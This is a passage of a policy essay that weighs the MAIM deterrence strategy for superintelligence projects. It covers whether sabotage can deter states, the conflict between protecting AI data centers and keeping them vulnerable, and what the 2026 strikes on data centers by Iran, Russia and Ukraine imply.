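If a state would gain 99 times as much from success as it would lose from failure, sabotage has to work more than 99 percent of the time to deter it. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. Trying and failing would then leave a state little worse off than giving up, so only certain failure would deter it. MIRI thinks sabotage falls far short of that, because developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and an attack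 is unlikely to reach all their hardware. It adds that many leaders dislike risk, so a lower chance of failure might be enough to deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a project, because a state that fears sabotage has to spend money on defenses that it could have spent on research. They add that if the state hardens its sites and refuses to talk, others learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider stronger measures. In the hardest cases, MAIM therefore depends on its most severe measures, which carry the greatest risk of war.

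Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined state could train underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that current data centers are too large and hot to bury easily. They are probably right for now, since the published tests of low-communication training across regions have used fairly small models. Their argument will weaken if those methods work for frontier models.

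### When protection weakens the deterrent

MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so it conflicts with most efforts to protect them. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, MAIM's author goes further and wants states to preserve their mutual vulnerability even as technology changes, for example by agreeing to keep their computing centralized.

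Partial protection could be especially dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain. Without less escalatory options, a frightened rival would have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles.

Other strategists want to make each side less afraid of losing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. But this approach also assumes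 that defenses could keep up with a superintelligence, which nobody has shown.

An operator can't leave a weakness that only a rival government will use, because criminals, insiders and autonomous agents can exploit the same unpatched server. For a while, operators may be able to keep out criminals but not the most capable states, which is roughly the balance Barnett and Scher describe. But capable agents are making skilled attacks easier, so security that stops a small criminal group may soon have to be nearly good enough to stop a state.

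The conflict is smaller for protections such as fire compartments, offline checkpoints and checks for tampering. These guard against accidents and criminals, and a rival has little reason to see them as preparation for a bid for dominance. Secret underground sites and private missile defenses would alarm a rival much more. If governments want to preserve some mutual vulnerability, the safer way is to agree to keep large clusters above ground, declared and open to inspection, while operators protect their networks as well as they can.

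### What the 2026 strikes say about MAIM

The strikes on data centers support MAIM's claim that states can disable large computing sites. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) emphasizes how little it cost Iran to disrupt systems that depend on AI. The strikes also show that governments are willing to attack privately owned data centers, at least in wartime.

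Iran's attacks on Amazon sites don't show that anyone can deter a bid for superintelligence. Balents (2026) notes in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign. Iran had no rival superintelligence project to protect, and the damaged sites are not known to have trained frontier models. Nobody had set a limit on AI development that Amazon then crossed.

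The exchange between Russia and Ukraine is slightly more informative. Each country could reach the other's data centers, and this mutual vulnerability did not stop either from attacking. Ukraine also hit sites in Russia that held AI supercomputers without provoking a nuclear response. But the two countries had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so the strikes changed little. A Chinese or American strike in peacetime would be a far greater shock.

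Iran's threat to the planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE comes closest to deterrence, since the UAE's rethink of the project suggests that a threat can influence where and how companies build. But dispersing the buildings or putting them underground would make them harder to hit, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on such campuses staying exposed to attack.
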